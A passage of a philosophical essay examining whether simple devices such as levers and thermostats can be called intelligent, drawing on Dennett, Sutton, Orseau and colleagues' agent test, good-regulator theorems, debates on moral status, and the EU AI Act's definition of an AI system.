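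A third way to describe the lever raises a harder problem. When somebody presses the long end down, the short end rises a quarter as far, so the lever divides by four. Measuring distances to n digits would give about 10ⁿ different results. Most pairs of results would be independent in the sense Choi uses for multiplication, since each contains digits that the other doesn't help to predict. The rule "divide by four" has a short, fixed description. It seems to follow that the lever knows how to divide by four, although the thermostat knows nothing.

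Choi's best reply is probably that a real lever isn't the same as its rule. To get another digit right, somebody would have to cut the arms more precisely, and a full description of the lever would have to include that precision. The description would then grow with the number of digits, as the adding circuit's does, so the lever would compute without knowing. A person doing long multiplication needs only more paper to handle more digits. This reply seems right, but it relies on how the device is built, not on the independence condition. Choi also concedes that a truly random source technically satisfies his condition, because its outputs are independent and unlimited. He excludes it by requiring that the outputs be correct for some domain. The density doesn't measure correctness, so a thermostat wired backwards has the same density as a working one.

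Even if one accepts Choi's definition, a system can meet it without having acquired its knowledge. He calls the ability to build or change a general method "understanding" and leaves it for later work. On his account, a calculator built with the right method knows how to multiply, just as Wang would allow that a thermostat knows its furnace warms the room. Premise 2 is harder to satisfy, because it requires an input to produce the knowledge.

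### Justified true belief

A traditional account in philosophy requires still more. Somebody knows that a room is cold only if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. McCarthy would say the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, and this belief is often true. But it is hard to see what could justify it. A person can point to a thermometer or the frost on the window, and can change their mind if they learn that the thermometer is broken. The thermostat can't consider reasons. A lever fails even the first condition, belief, because ascribing beliefs to it explains nothing.

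One could count a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. A well-placed thermostat might then have justified beliefs, if it has beliefs at all. But even a justified true belief may be true only by luck, a problem that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Suppose a usually reliable thermostat sits in front of a new crack in the wall. A cold draught closes its contact, and the room happens to be cold as well. If the draught would have closed the contact however warm the room was, the thermostat's state is true but seems too accidental to be knowledge.

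Dretske avoids both difficulties by dropping justification and requiring that information cause the belief. The draught carries no information about the room, so the thermostat in front of the crack wouldn't know that the room was cold even if it had beliefs. He also wanted to allow that frogs, rats and dogs might know things, without assuming that they can weigh evidence. That is a good reason not to require justification, but it doesn't rescue premise 2, because a state can vary with an input and affect an output without being a belief.

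## Whether a definition that includes everything is informative

A defender of the inclusive view can still insist on the loosest sense of "knowledge" and accept that levers and sand piles are intelligent. This is consistent, but a word that applies to everything doesn't distinguish one thing from another. Someone told that a device is intelligent would gain no information, because no other answer was possible.

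In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang discusses a 1995 proposal that all of computer science belongs to AI. He calls a concept this broad "vacant and trivial". If every problem a computer solves takes some intelligence, "AI" just means "computer application", and Wang asks why anyone would need a new concept for that. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) makes a similar criticism of "agent", which can refer to a program, a party to an economic decision or a substance that affects living things. Wolfram compares intelligence with life. People once thought that practically anything that moved spontaneously and responded to stimuli must be alive, but an automatic door might also meet that description.

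### Mass and electric charge

Even if calling something "intelligent to some degree" is uninformative, saying that one thing is more intelligent than another could be very informative. Every ordinary object has mass, for example, but the concept is useful because mass varies and we can use it to make predictions. Without friction, a push of 10 newtons accelerates a 2 kg trolley at 5 m/s² and a 5 kg trolley at 2 m/s². Temperature likewise lets us predict which way heat will flow when two objects touch.

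This reply works only if the inclusive view includes a way to measure how intelligent something is. Wang agrees that intelligence is a matter of degree, but he expects a definition to give some guidance on how to determine it. The inclusive view gives none, and the measures others have proposed don't help it much. The number of bits a controller gathers limits how much feedback can reduce uncertainty, but a lever has no feedback. The measure in *Universal Intelligence* gives even a stone a positive score, but only because of where its scale starts.

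Some measures of intelligence can be zero for things that act, just as electric charge is zero for the neutron. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) treats intelligence as a continuous variable but says that a simple control system can be an agent without being intelligent. Such a system has a goal and makes decisions, but intelligence in the paper's sense also requires learning, stored knowledge and reasoning.

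The AI researcher Richard Sutton gave a reason to place the thermostat above the lever. In a note that followed *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) called a thermostat "slightly mindlike" because it converts a large physical quantity, the warmth of a house, into a tiny movement of metal, which then lights the furnace. Eyes and muscles are similar, since the signals between them are also small and easy to redirect. A lever has no such signal. When somebody presses the long end down 40 cm with 245 N, all of the roughly 98 joules of work goes into raising the stone.

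By itself, this would also make a light switch slightly mindlike. But Sutton thinks a mind also needs a purpose, and he borrows a test from the psychologist William James. An air bubble that rises through water into an upturned jar stays there, while a frog in the same position keeps trying until it finds a way round the rim. The frog varies its means to reach a fixed end. A thermostat also has a fixed end, but it has only one means, so it can't do anything else if the furnace breaks down.

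### The intentional stance

Purposes may not be entirely inside the systems that have them. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether something has beliefs and desires depends on how well people can predict it by assuming that it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do:

- **The physical stance** uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner is using it.
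- **The design stance** assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. This fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.
- **The intentional stance** treats the system as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

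The intentional stance works for people almost all the time. Dennett also applies it to chess computers, clams and thermostats, saying that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. He even uses it for lightning, citing an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best.

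Dennett means this literally. He holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer. Whether a system is a believer is, for him, an objective fact, but only somebody who adopts the strategy can see it.

If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a rational agent, then everything seems to have them. Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture hall, which one could treat as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that treating the lectern this way gives people no predictive power they didn't already have.

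The same answer applies to the lever. Suppose we say it wants the stone to be up whenever it believes somebody is pushing with more than 245 N. This description correctly predicts when the stone will rise, but only because somebody has already calculated the threshold from the balance of forces. If the stone moves nearer the pivot, they have to calculate it again. The description also doesn't predict how far the stone will rise or when the bar will snap. Mechanics predicts both, so treating the lever as a believer adds a step and loses information.

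The thermostat is a better case, because a householder who knows nothing about brass and steel can still predict when the heating will come on. But the householder can make the same prediction from what the thermostat is designed to do, which Dennett calls the design stance, without mentioning beliefs. Dennett thinks beliefs become harder to avoid as a device gets more ways of finding things out. An ordinary thermostat's states aren't clearly about temperature, since the same switch could be connected to a water tank to control the level. If the device could also see people shivering and work out that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December, it would be much harder to interpret its states as being about anything other than temperature.

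### One rule or many

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett mostly agrees with Dennett but wants a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he says that beliefs and desires belong in an explanation only when they unify behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common.

His example is a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. Another animal might respond to many different sights and smells with many different movements. In each case it does something that could get it food, and the cases have nothing else in common. No single rule about stimuli and movements covers them, so it is reasonable to say that the animal wanted food and thought this was a way to get it. This explanation also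 supports a prediction such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which a list of reflexes wouldn't.

This condition excludes the thermostat, which closes a contact whenever its strip is cold enough, and it excludes the lever even more clearly. McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats on the grounds that the same beliefs fit devices of many designs, but the rule "signal for heat below the set point" also fits them all. Bennett accepts that unity comes in degrees, but says that things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

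The condition is good because it explains why talk of beliefs seems natural for a dog and silly for a lever, and because it doesn't depend on what either is made of. It is less clear how many rules it takes before a belief becomes the better explanation.

### The owner and the repairman

Sutton returned to the thermostat in a 2016 note, starting from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This definition leaves open what it is to have a goal, and Sutton answered that a system has one if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat therefore has a goal for its owner, who most usefully understands it as something that keeps the house at a steady temperature, but not for a repairman, who needs to know about the strip and the contact. Similarly, a weak player does best to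 assume that a chess program wants to checkmate them, while the person who wrote it may predict its moves better from the code.

Sutton accepts that having a goal is a relation between the system and an observer. This makes disagreements about thermostats easy to resolve, since the owner and the repairman are both right. It is harder to accept about people, because a patient wouldn't stop having aims if a brain surgeon found it more useful during an operation to think about the patient's neurons than about those aims. Sutton could reply that thinking about aims remains more useful for almost every other purpose, but then he needs a way to combine the purposes of different observers.

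His definition does explain why the lever seems a worse candidate for intelligence than the thermostat. The lever's mechanism is so simple that hardly anyone would understand it better through its outcomes.

### Testing for agents

Predictive success can be calculated, so it is a more precise criterion than usefulness. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a statistical test that compares two ways of predicting a system. One treats the system as a device, which responds to each situation according to a fixed rule. The other treats it as an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. Either may make occasional errors.

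Their system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The test has four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses a path for the triangle and records its moves.
2. The device model tries to predict each move from the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 4 possible moves and 6 kinds of cell, so there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ exact rules, or about 280 trillion. The model averages over all of them and over versions with errors.
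3. The agent model assumes that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. It works out the best moves towards each balloon, allows for errors, and averages over the four goals.
4. If A is the probability that the agent model gave to the actual moves, and D is the probability from the device model, then, starting from even odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is A / (A + D).

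The probabilities are tiny, so the table gives the negative of their natural logarithms. A lower number means a better prediction.

| The triangle's path | Device model | Agent model | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
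| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent model by e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because no simple rule would have taken the triangle there. The path that changes direction favours the agent model only if the model allows the goal to change. Otherwise its figure is 92.1, and the device model scores better.

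Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule about turning explains the triangle's path better than a desire to avoid the walls, though they admit that the desire is a tempting explanation. However, their agent model allowed only balloons as goals, so it didn't test whether the triangle wanted to avoid the walls. The result shows only that the triangle wasn't after a balloon.

A purely reactive system isn't necessarily a device in this test. For example, one part of the Go program AlphaGo picks a move without looking ahead, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple.

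Their formulas can be applied to a thermostat that someone watches respond correctly 20 times, 10 in a cold room and 10 in a warm one. The device model starts with no information about what the thermostat does in a cold room, so it gives the first response a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. The product is 1/11. The model learns the warm-room response separately, so D is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. An agent model whose only goal is a comfortable room learns from all 20 responses together, so A is 1/21. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 121/142, or about 85%.

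For a lever observed 10 times with a push and 10 times without, D is again 1/121. If the lever's goal is to have the stone up, it succeeds only half the time, and the probability of that record under the agent model is about 1 in 3.9 million. The record is therefore about 32,000 times more probable under the device model.

But an observer could instead give the lever the goal of having the stone up exactly when somebody is pushing. The lever would then succeed every time and also get 85%. This goal only restates the lever's rule. In the general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe, with each extra bit halving the weight. Three extra bits would bring the 85% down to 42%. The thermostat's 85% would fall in the same way, so treating it as a borderline case seems about right.

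### Does good control require a model?

Another attempt to find something mental in simple controllers comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If this were true in a strong sense, any working thermostat would contain a model of its room, which is close to knowing something about the room.

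The theorem itself is weaker. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, a regulator is optimal if it leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this regulator is a simplified copy of the system, with one response for each of the system's states.

The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes runs the heater when the room is cold and sometimes doesn't. If the two choices lead to different outcomes, always making the same choice would leave less uncertainty about the outcome, so the regulator isn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is unnecessary, and a regulator without it would be simpler.

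So the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. A thermostat that chose at random between two identical heaters would keep the room just as steady, but its choice of heater wouldn't correspond to anything in the room. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has exact information about the system's state, which hardly any real controller has. And its definition of "model" is so weak that if the same action is best in every state, a device that always performs that action counts as a model with a single state.

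Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, at least for systems that change in discrete steps and without chance. They replace the idea of a copy with that of a belief an observer ascribes to the agent. The observer first chooses which combined states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the two never leave once they are in it. For each state of the agent, the observer then takes the agent to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

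A small thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step while the furnace runs and cools by one degree per step while it is idle. The thermostat stops the furnace when the room reaches 21 °C and starts it at 19 °C, and the observer counts any temperature from 19 to 21 °C as good. If the room starts within this range with the furnace running below 21 °C, the cycle repeats indefinitely:

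| Furnace | Room | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 19 °C | Running at 20 °C |
| Running | 20 °C | Idle at 21 °C |
| Idle | 21 °C | Idle at 20 °C |
| Idle | 20 °C | Running at 19 °C |

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C while the furnace runs, and at 20 or 21 °C while the furnace is idle. These beliefs change as a careful person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and then heated it by a degree would expect 20 or 21 °C. If a sensor then reported 21 °C, they could rule out 20 °C. The theorem also allows them to forget this and keep only "20 or 21 °C", as the thermostat does.

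Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator, and that the regulator will always act in a way that keeps its goal satisfied according to those beliefs. But they don't think every such belief is worth taking seriously. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue, and the interpretation reflects what the detective knows. Most systems lie somewhere between the two.

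A lever can't keep a stone up after the person pushing it lets go, so it isn't a good regulator of the stone's height. But if the observer wants the stone to be up exactly when somebody is pushing, the lever is a good regulator, and its raised bar "believes" that somebody is pushing. This belief is less trivial than the doorstop's, because it changes when the push does. But to attribute it to the lever, the observer only had to choose a goal that matches what the lever does anyway.

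The theorem therefore gives little support to the inclusive view. If an observer can ascribe beliefs to anything that achieves some goal, and can choose the goal, then such a description is too easy to satisfy to be a sign of intelligence. Virgo and colleagues agree that the observer's choices matter, but stress that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. They suggest looking for numerical measures to compare interpretations, and think there is more to say about how closely an agent is intertwined with its environment. A measure of this closeness might be the quantity the inclusive view lacks, but they don't provide one.

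### Carnap's four conditions

None of this proves that anyone who uses "intelligent" for levers has made a mistake, because people can define words as they like. They can still choose badly. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out four conditions for replacing an everyday concept with a more precise one, and Wang applies them to intelligence:

- **Similarity.** The new concept should cover most of what people already use the word for. It doesn't have to match every use. Wang thinks a definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary person but shouldn't apply to everything.
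- **Exactness.** The definition should settle which things the concept applies to and, if it comes in degrees, how to determine them.
- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help people discover or build things. For AI, Wang wants a definition that gives research a clear goal.
- **Simplicity.** A simpler concept is easier to use, though this matters less if it fails the other conditions.

Surveys provide some evidence about similarity. Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked people how far they agreed with various published definitions of human and machine intelligence. According to their invitation, reprinted in CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, they wanted opinions from professionals in different sectors and hoped to arrive at a common message about the goal and definition of AI. Wang's definition received the most agreement of those for machine intelligence. People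 who volunteer for such a survey probably know more about AI than most, so the result is better evidence of what specialists accept than of how everybody uses the word.

*Research Community Perspectives* (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields including language technology, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. The criteria of intelligence they agreed on most were generalization, adaptability and reasoning, and the lever has none of these. Only 29% considered the language systems of the time intelligent. Models have improved a great deal since, but researchers who hesitated to call those systems intelligent would be very unlikely to call a lever intelligent.

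Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think Wang's definition is too narrow. They agree that coping with too little knowledge is an important sign of intelligence, and that a nematode worm can thrive on simple strategies in a stable environment without much intelligence. But they describe a "Resilient Expert", a system with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it can handle any problem it meets. Wang's definition may exclude this system, although most people would probably call it intelligent.

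The table scores the main accounts of intelligence from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on each condition. The scores are rough judgements, and somebody else might reasonably change several by a point.

| Account of intelligence | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring and applying knowledge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Familiar and short, but both verbs are vague |
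| Turning any input into an action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Clear about what counts, but gives no degrees |
| Control of energy through information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fits thermostats and plants, but has no agreed unit |
| Adapting with too little knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Guides AI design, but may leave out experts |
| Learning new skills efficiently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Led to the ARC tests, but the formula has many terms |
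| Useful internal structure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Credits old knowledge, but is unclear about thermostats |
| Success across many environments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Supports theorems, but depends on the reference machine |
| The general factor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Explains how scores relate, but not for a single system |
| A checklist of human abilities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Shows where a system is weak, but is tied to people |
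| The right kind of inner process | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Excludes look-up tables, but can't say what qualifies |
| Free judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fits people's view of themselves, but has no test |
| More useful to describe by outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Leads to a test for agents, but depends on the observer |

Carnap's conditions often conflict, and Wang points out that researchers will weight them differently, so there is no single correct ranking of definitions. But Wang's own definition scores at least as well as the inclusive view on every condition and better on two, so on these scores no choice of weights could put the inclusive view ahead.

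Of the inclusive view's scores, its defenders have most reason to dispute the zero for fruitfulness. Biologists who expect to find intelligence in unlikely places are more willing to run experiments on slime moulds, and some of those experiments have had positive results. That might justify raising the score to 1, but the view would still be behind because it fits ordinary use so badly. A biologist who thinks that intelligence requires learning would also have had just as much reason to run the experiments, since they succeeded by testing whether a cell's past changes its behaviour.

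## What the inclusive view would mean for moral status and law

A badly chosen definition of intelligence can do harm because people attach moral and legal consequences to the word. Many people think that a being's intelligence is a reason to treat it well, and lawmakers have written special rules for artificial intelligence. If every thermostat is intelligent, somebody has to decide whether thermostats deserve good treatment and whether those rules cover them.

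Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. A dog matters in this way even if nobody owns or likes it, while most people think a cup matters only because somebody might want it. Three claims about moral status and intelligence can't all be true:

- Thermostats are intelligent.
- Whatever is intelligent has moral status.
- Thermostats have no moral status.

Defenders of the inclusive view accept the first claim, so they must reject the second or third. They could also say that only a large amount of intelligence confers moral status, but then they would need a way to measure intelligence, which their view lacks.

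The acquire-and-apply definition concerns knowledge, not feelings or interests. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about moral status from it has to add a premise about what moral status depends on.

### If intelligence doesn't confer moral status

Rejecting the second claim is the easier choice. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, writes that intelligence is mainly about doing things and consciousness mainly about being. Consciousness is what a person loses under a general anaesthetic, and in his view moral status comes with it. People tend to assume that the two go together because they do in humans, and Seth thinks fluent language strengthens this assumption. He knows of nobody who has claimed that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is conscious, although it works in much the same way as the language models that some people think are conscious.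 If Seth is right to separate intelligence from consciousness, a thermostat could be intelligent without having moral status.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future. One of the two routes they describe is consciousness, especially sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is widely accepted as enough for moral status, because pain matters directly to whoever feels it. Nothing about a thermostat's strip of brass and steel suggests that a cold room feels unpleasant to it.

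Even on this view, intelligence could be evidence of moral status without conferring it. Long and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may turn out to be a plausible indicator of consciousness in AI, since some abilities, such as keeping track of one's own thinking, may contribute to both. But this applies only to a demanding kind of intelligence. The ability to turn an input into an action does not indicate consciousness, because everything that acts has it.

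Their other route is agency, and here the thermostat is harder to exclude. Long and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" can mean anything that senses its surroundings and responds, which includes thermostats, and that some people might think this is enough for moral status. They set that view aside and describe three more demanding levels:

- **Intentional agency** is the ability to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions.
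- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to accept or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **Rational agency** adds the ability to judge whether they are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct.

The thermostat doesn't reach the second level, since even McCarthy denied that it has beliefs about its own beliefs. But it may reach the first if it literally has the beliefs and the goal he ascribes to it. According to one of the main theories of welfare, a life goes better when its desires are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated, and some philosophers extend this to beings that feel nothing. If they are right, a thermostat with a goal would be worse off whenever the furnace ran out of fuel.

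Bennett's condition gives a better reason to reject this conclusion than the claim that only conscious beings have real desires, which Long and colleagues leave open. One rule covers everything the thermostat does, so talk of desires adds nothing. McCarthy's way of talking helps people find a stuck valve, but a useful description doesn't create something that can be harmed. This reply wouldn't work for an AI system that pursued its goals in many unrelated ways.

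Several other writers think moral status may be possible without consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists some of them, including Ladak, who concludes that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have it. A thermostat has one very simple goal, so it would probably not qualify. The same list includes Gunkel, who denies that moral status rests on any property. If he is right, no definition of intelligence could settle who has moral status.

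In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers tests whether intelligence matters morally without consciousness by imagining zombies, which behave like humans but have no experiences. If a runaway trolley will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he judges that one should save the human, which suggests that the zombies' intelligence doesn't give them the moral status of people. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, in case they matter. He finds it arguable that intelligence, rationality and agency confer some moral status on their own. So even someone inclined to think that consciousness is necessary for moral status can have doubts about rejecting this idea entirely. Those doubts concern beings as capable as people, though, and don't extend to devices as simple as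 a thermostat.

### If thermostats have moral status

The other choice is to accept that thermostats matter for their own sake. The most serious argument for this is that they might be conscious. Chalmers considers this possibility in *The Conscious Mind*, under the heading "What is it like to be a thermostat?", where he explores the idea that experience accompanies all information. His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If the idea is right, a different experience corresponds to each state. He first compares these experiences to seeing only black, white or grey, but then says that even this is far too rich, since a field of grey has a shape and the thermostat's experience would have no structure at all.

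Chalmers supports this by moving down a scale from humans through dogs, mice, fish and slugs to thermostats, and asking where consciousness would disappear. A defender of the inclusive view might use a similar scale for intelligence, but the argument is stronger for consciousness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, because the word "bald" is vague. Chalmers thinks it is much less plausible that a system could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. So if consciousness stops somewhere on the scale, one extra part must make the difference between no experience and some, and any particular place for this seems arbitrary. Intelligence could easily be vague in the way baldness is, and then it would need no exact boundary. Chalmers writes that a thermostat may have experiences but is not "in the least intelligent".

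He calls the question of whether thermostats are conscious very much open, and considers the alternative that only certain kinds of information come with experience. He is more cautious about rocks. A rock has states that carry information, since it expands and contracts, but nobody identifies it as an information processor. He would therefore say that a rock contains systems with experiences, but wouldn't quite say that the rock itself has any, and the same probably applies to the lever.

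Chalmers compared thermostats with simple neural networks in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had offered a small network as a model of consciousness, and Chalmers asked why a thermostat would not do as well, since it also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. It even captures the most important distinction in temperature, between hot and cold. He pointed out that neither model explains why there should be any experience. Each explains how a system tells things apart and acts on the difference, and a more complicated model would only explain more of the same. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get from the acquire-and-apply definition to consciousness, because a complete account of how a thermostat acquires and applies information would still leave open whether it feels anything.

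Even a conscious thermostat might not have moral status. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. He judges that it doesn't matter for its own sake, because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure, but somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, meaning that it matters to some extent but less than a human does. A thermostat with three structureless experiences would be in much the same position as the blob.

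A defender could reply that a small chance of moral status adds up when there are enough thermostats. Chalmers reasons this way about zombies, arguing that a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them over one chicken. By the same arithmetic, if each thermostat had a one-in-a-million chance of mattering as much as a chicken, ten million thermostats would count for as much as ten chickens. But a householder still wouldn't know how to treat a thermostat. A kind owner would keep it in its heating state as much as possible if that state were pleasant, and as little as possible if it were unpleasant, but there is no evidence for either. Keeping old thermostats instead of throwing them away would be safer only if their experiences were worth having.

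Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, goes further than Chalmers. He defines a computation as any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions. Every physical process is then a computation, and he holds that each has its own kind of consciousness. His view covers the lever as well as the thermostat, and it is close to the inclusive view with "conscious" in place of "intelligent".

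Tomasik's view doesn't show that levers deserve moral concern, though. He describes attributing consciousness to simple things as "a kind of poetry" and suggests calling a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. Someone who feels no concern about levers would therefore say they aren't conscious, and Tomasik couldn't change that person's mind by appealing to the levers' consciousness. He could instead appeal to similarities with pain, which he expects to include operations such as classifying a stimulus as bad, reacting against it, learning from it, concentrating on its source, and giving up other valuable things to escape it. A thermostat arguably does the first two when a room gets cold, but a lever does none of them. Tomasik also allows concern to fall very steeply from complex systems to simple ones, so in practice he could agree with almost everyone about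 how to treat a thermostat.

Tomasik also argues that a system becomes more sentient when it directs more intelligence at its own mind, because intelligence is the ability to understand things and sentience is understanding one's own emotions, drives and other mental states. He admits that the argument "does no real work", because "understanding" is as hard to define as "intelligence" and "sentience". The argument also wouldn't support the claim that a thermostat is sentient, since a thermostat directs nothing at its own states.

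Researchers also disagree about whether consciousness has a threshold. In notes of a 2016 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser holds that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. Tomasik holds that each feature adds some consciousness by itself. Both views are compatible with the acquire-and-apply definition of intelligence.

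### How the law excludes thermostats

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem, because a law about AI needs a definition that doesn't cover every machine. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. A thermostat comes close to meeting this definition, since a person sets the temperature and the device decides when to run the furnace.

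The member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on it the following March. The revised version requires that a system infer how to generate its outputs from the input it receives. The European Union used nearly the same wording in its AI Act of 2024. Article 3(1) of the Act, as adopted, describes an AI system in these terms:

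- It runs on a machine.
- Its designers meant it to act with at least some independence from people.
- It may keep adapting after people start using it.
- It has objectives, whether or not anybody has stated them.
- It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Outputs include predictions, recommendations, decisions and content such as text.
- What it produces can affect physical objects or digital spaces.

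The EU's definition differs from the OECD's mainly by making autonomy part of the definition. The OECD adds, in a separate sentence, that AI systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are.

Neither version mentions knowledge or intelligence, and both rely mainly on the word "infers" to exclude simple devices. If the word only meant deriving an output from an input, a thermostat would infer from a cold strip that the furnace should run. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) instead apply "infers how" mainly to the building of a system rather than its use, and cite the OECD's memorandum for this distinction. In this sense, a system infers if its developers used machine learning, which derives a method from data, or logic- and knowledge-based techniques, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have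 encoded. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically carry out rules written only by people.

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and issued the final text on 29 July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final text excludes four kinds of system:

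- **Basic data processing.** These systems follow fixed instructions, like a database that lists every customer who bought a certain product last month.
- **Classical heuristics.** An example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by rules its programmers chose, without learning from data.
- **Simple prediction.** An example is using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.
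- **Help with established calculations.** Some weather simulations use machine learning to approximate how clouds behave, so that the forecast is ready sooner.

The guidelines don't discuss levers or household thermostats, but their general tests are easy to apply. The table leaves out adaptiveness because a system doesn't need it to qualify.

| Condition | Lever | Mechanical thermostat | Electronic thermostat with a fixed rule | Learning thermostat |
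|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs by computation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts with some independence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an objective | Only its user's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | No | No | Depends on its method |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **AI system** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Depends on its method** |

One could argue that the bending strip in the mechanical thermostat computes, since the guidelines accept even biological systems if they provide computing capacity. The thermostat would still fail the requirement to infer, because an engineer wrote its rule. The electronic thermostat is the clearest example, since that is the only requirement it fails.

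The learning thermostat could count as AI under the guidelines or not, depending on how it learns. If it just averages the times the family came home last month, it is much like the temperature forecast that the guidelines exclude. If it finds complicated patterns in movement, weather and past use, it is closer to one of their examples of AI, a system that estimates energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and people's behaviour. Either way, its maker would probably have few obligations under the Act. Most of the Act's rules apply only to the riskiest uses, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

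Because adaptiveness is optional, two thermostats that behave identically can differ in law. Suppose a machine-learning program works out a complicated heating timetable for the first thermostat from thousands of households' data before it leaves the factory, and the timetable never changes afterwards. An engineer types the same timetable into the second. Only the first could be an AI system. This resembles Dretske's view that a state's history affects whether it is a belief. A more practical reason for the legal distinction could be that people find it harder to check a method that nobody wrote.

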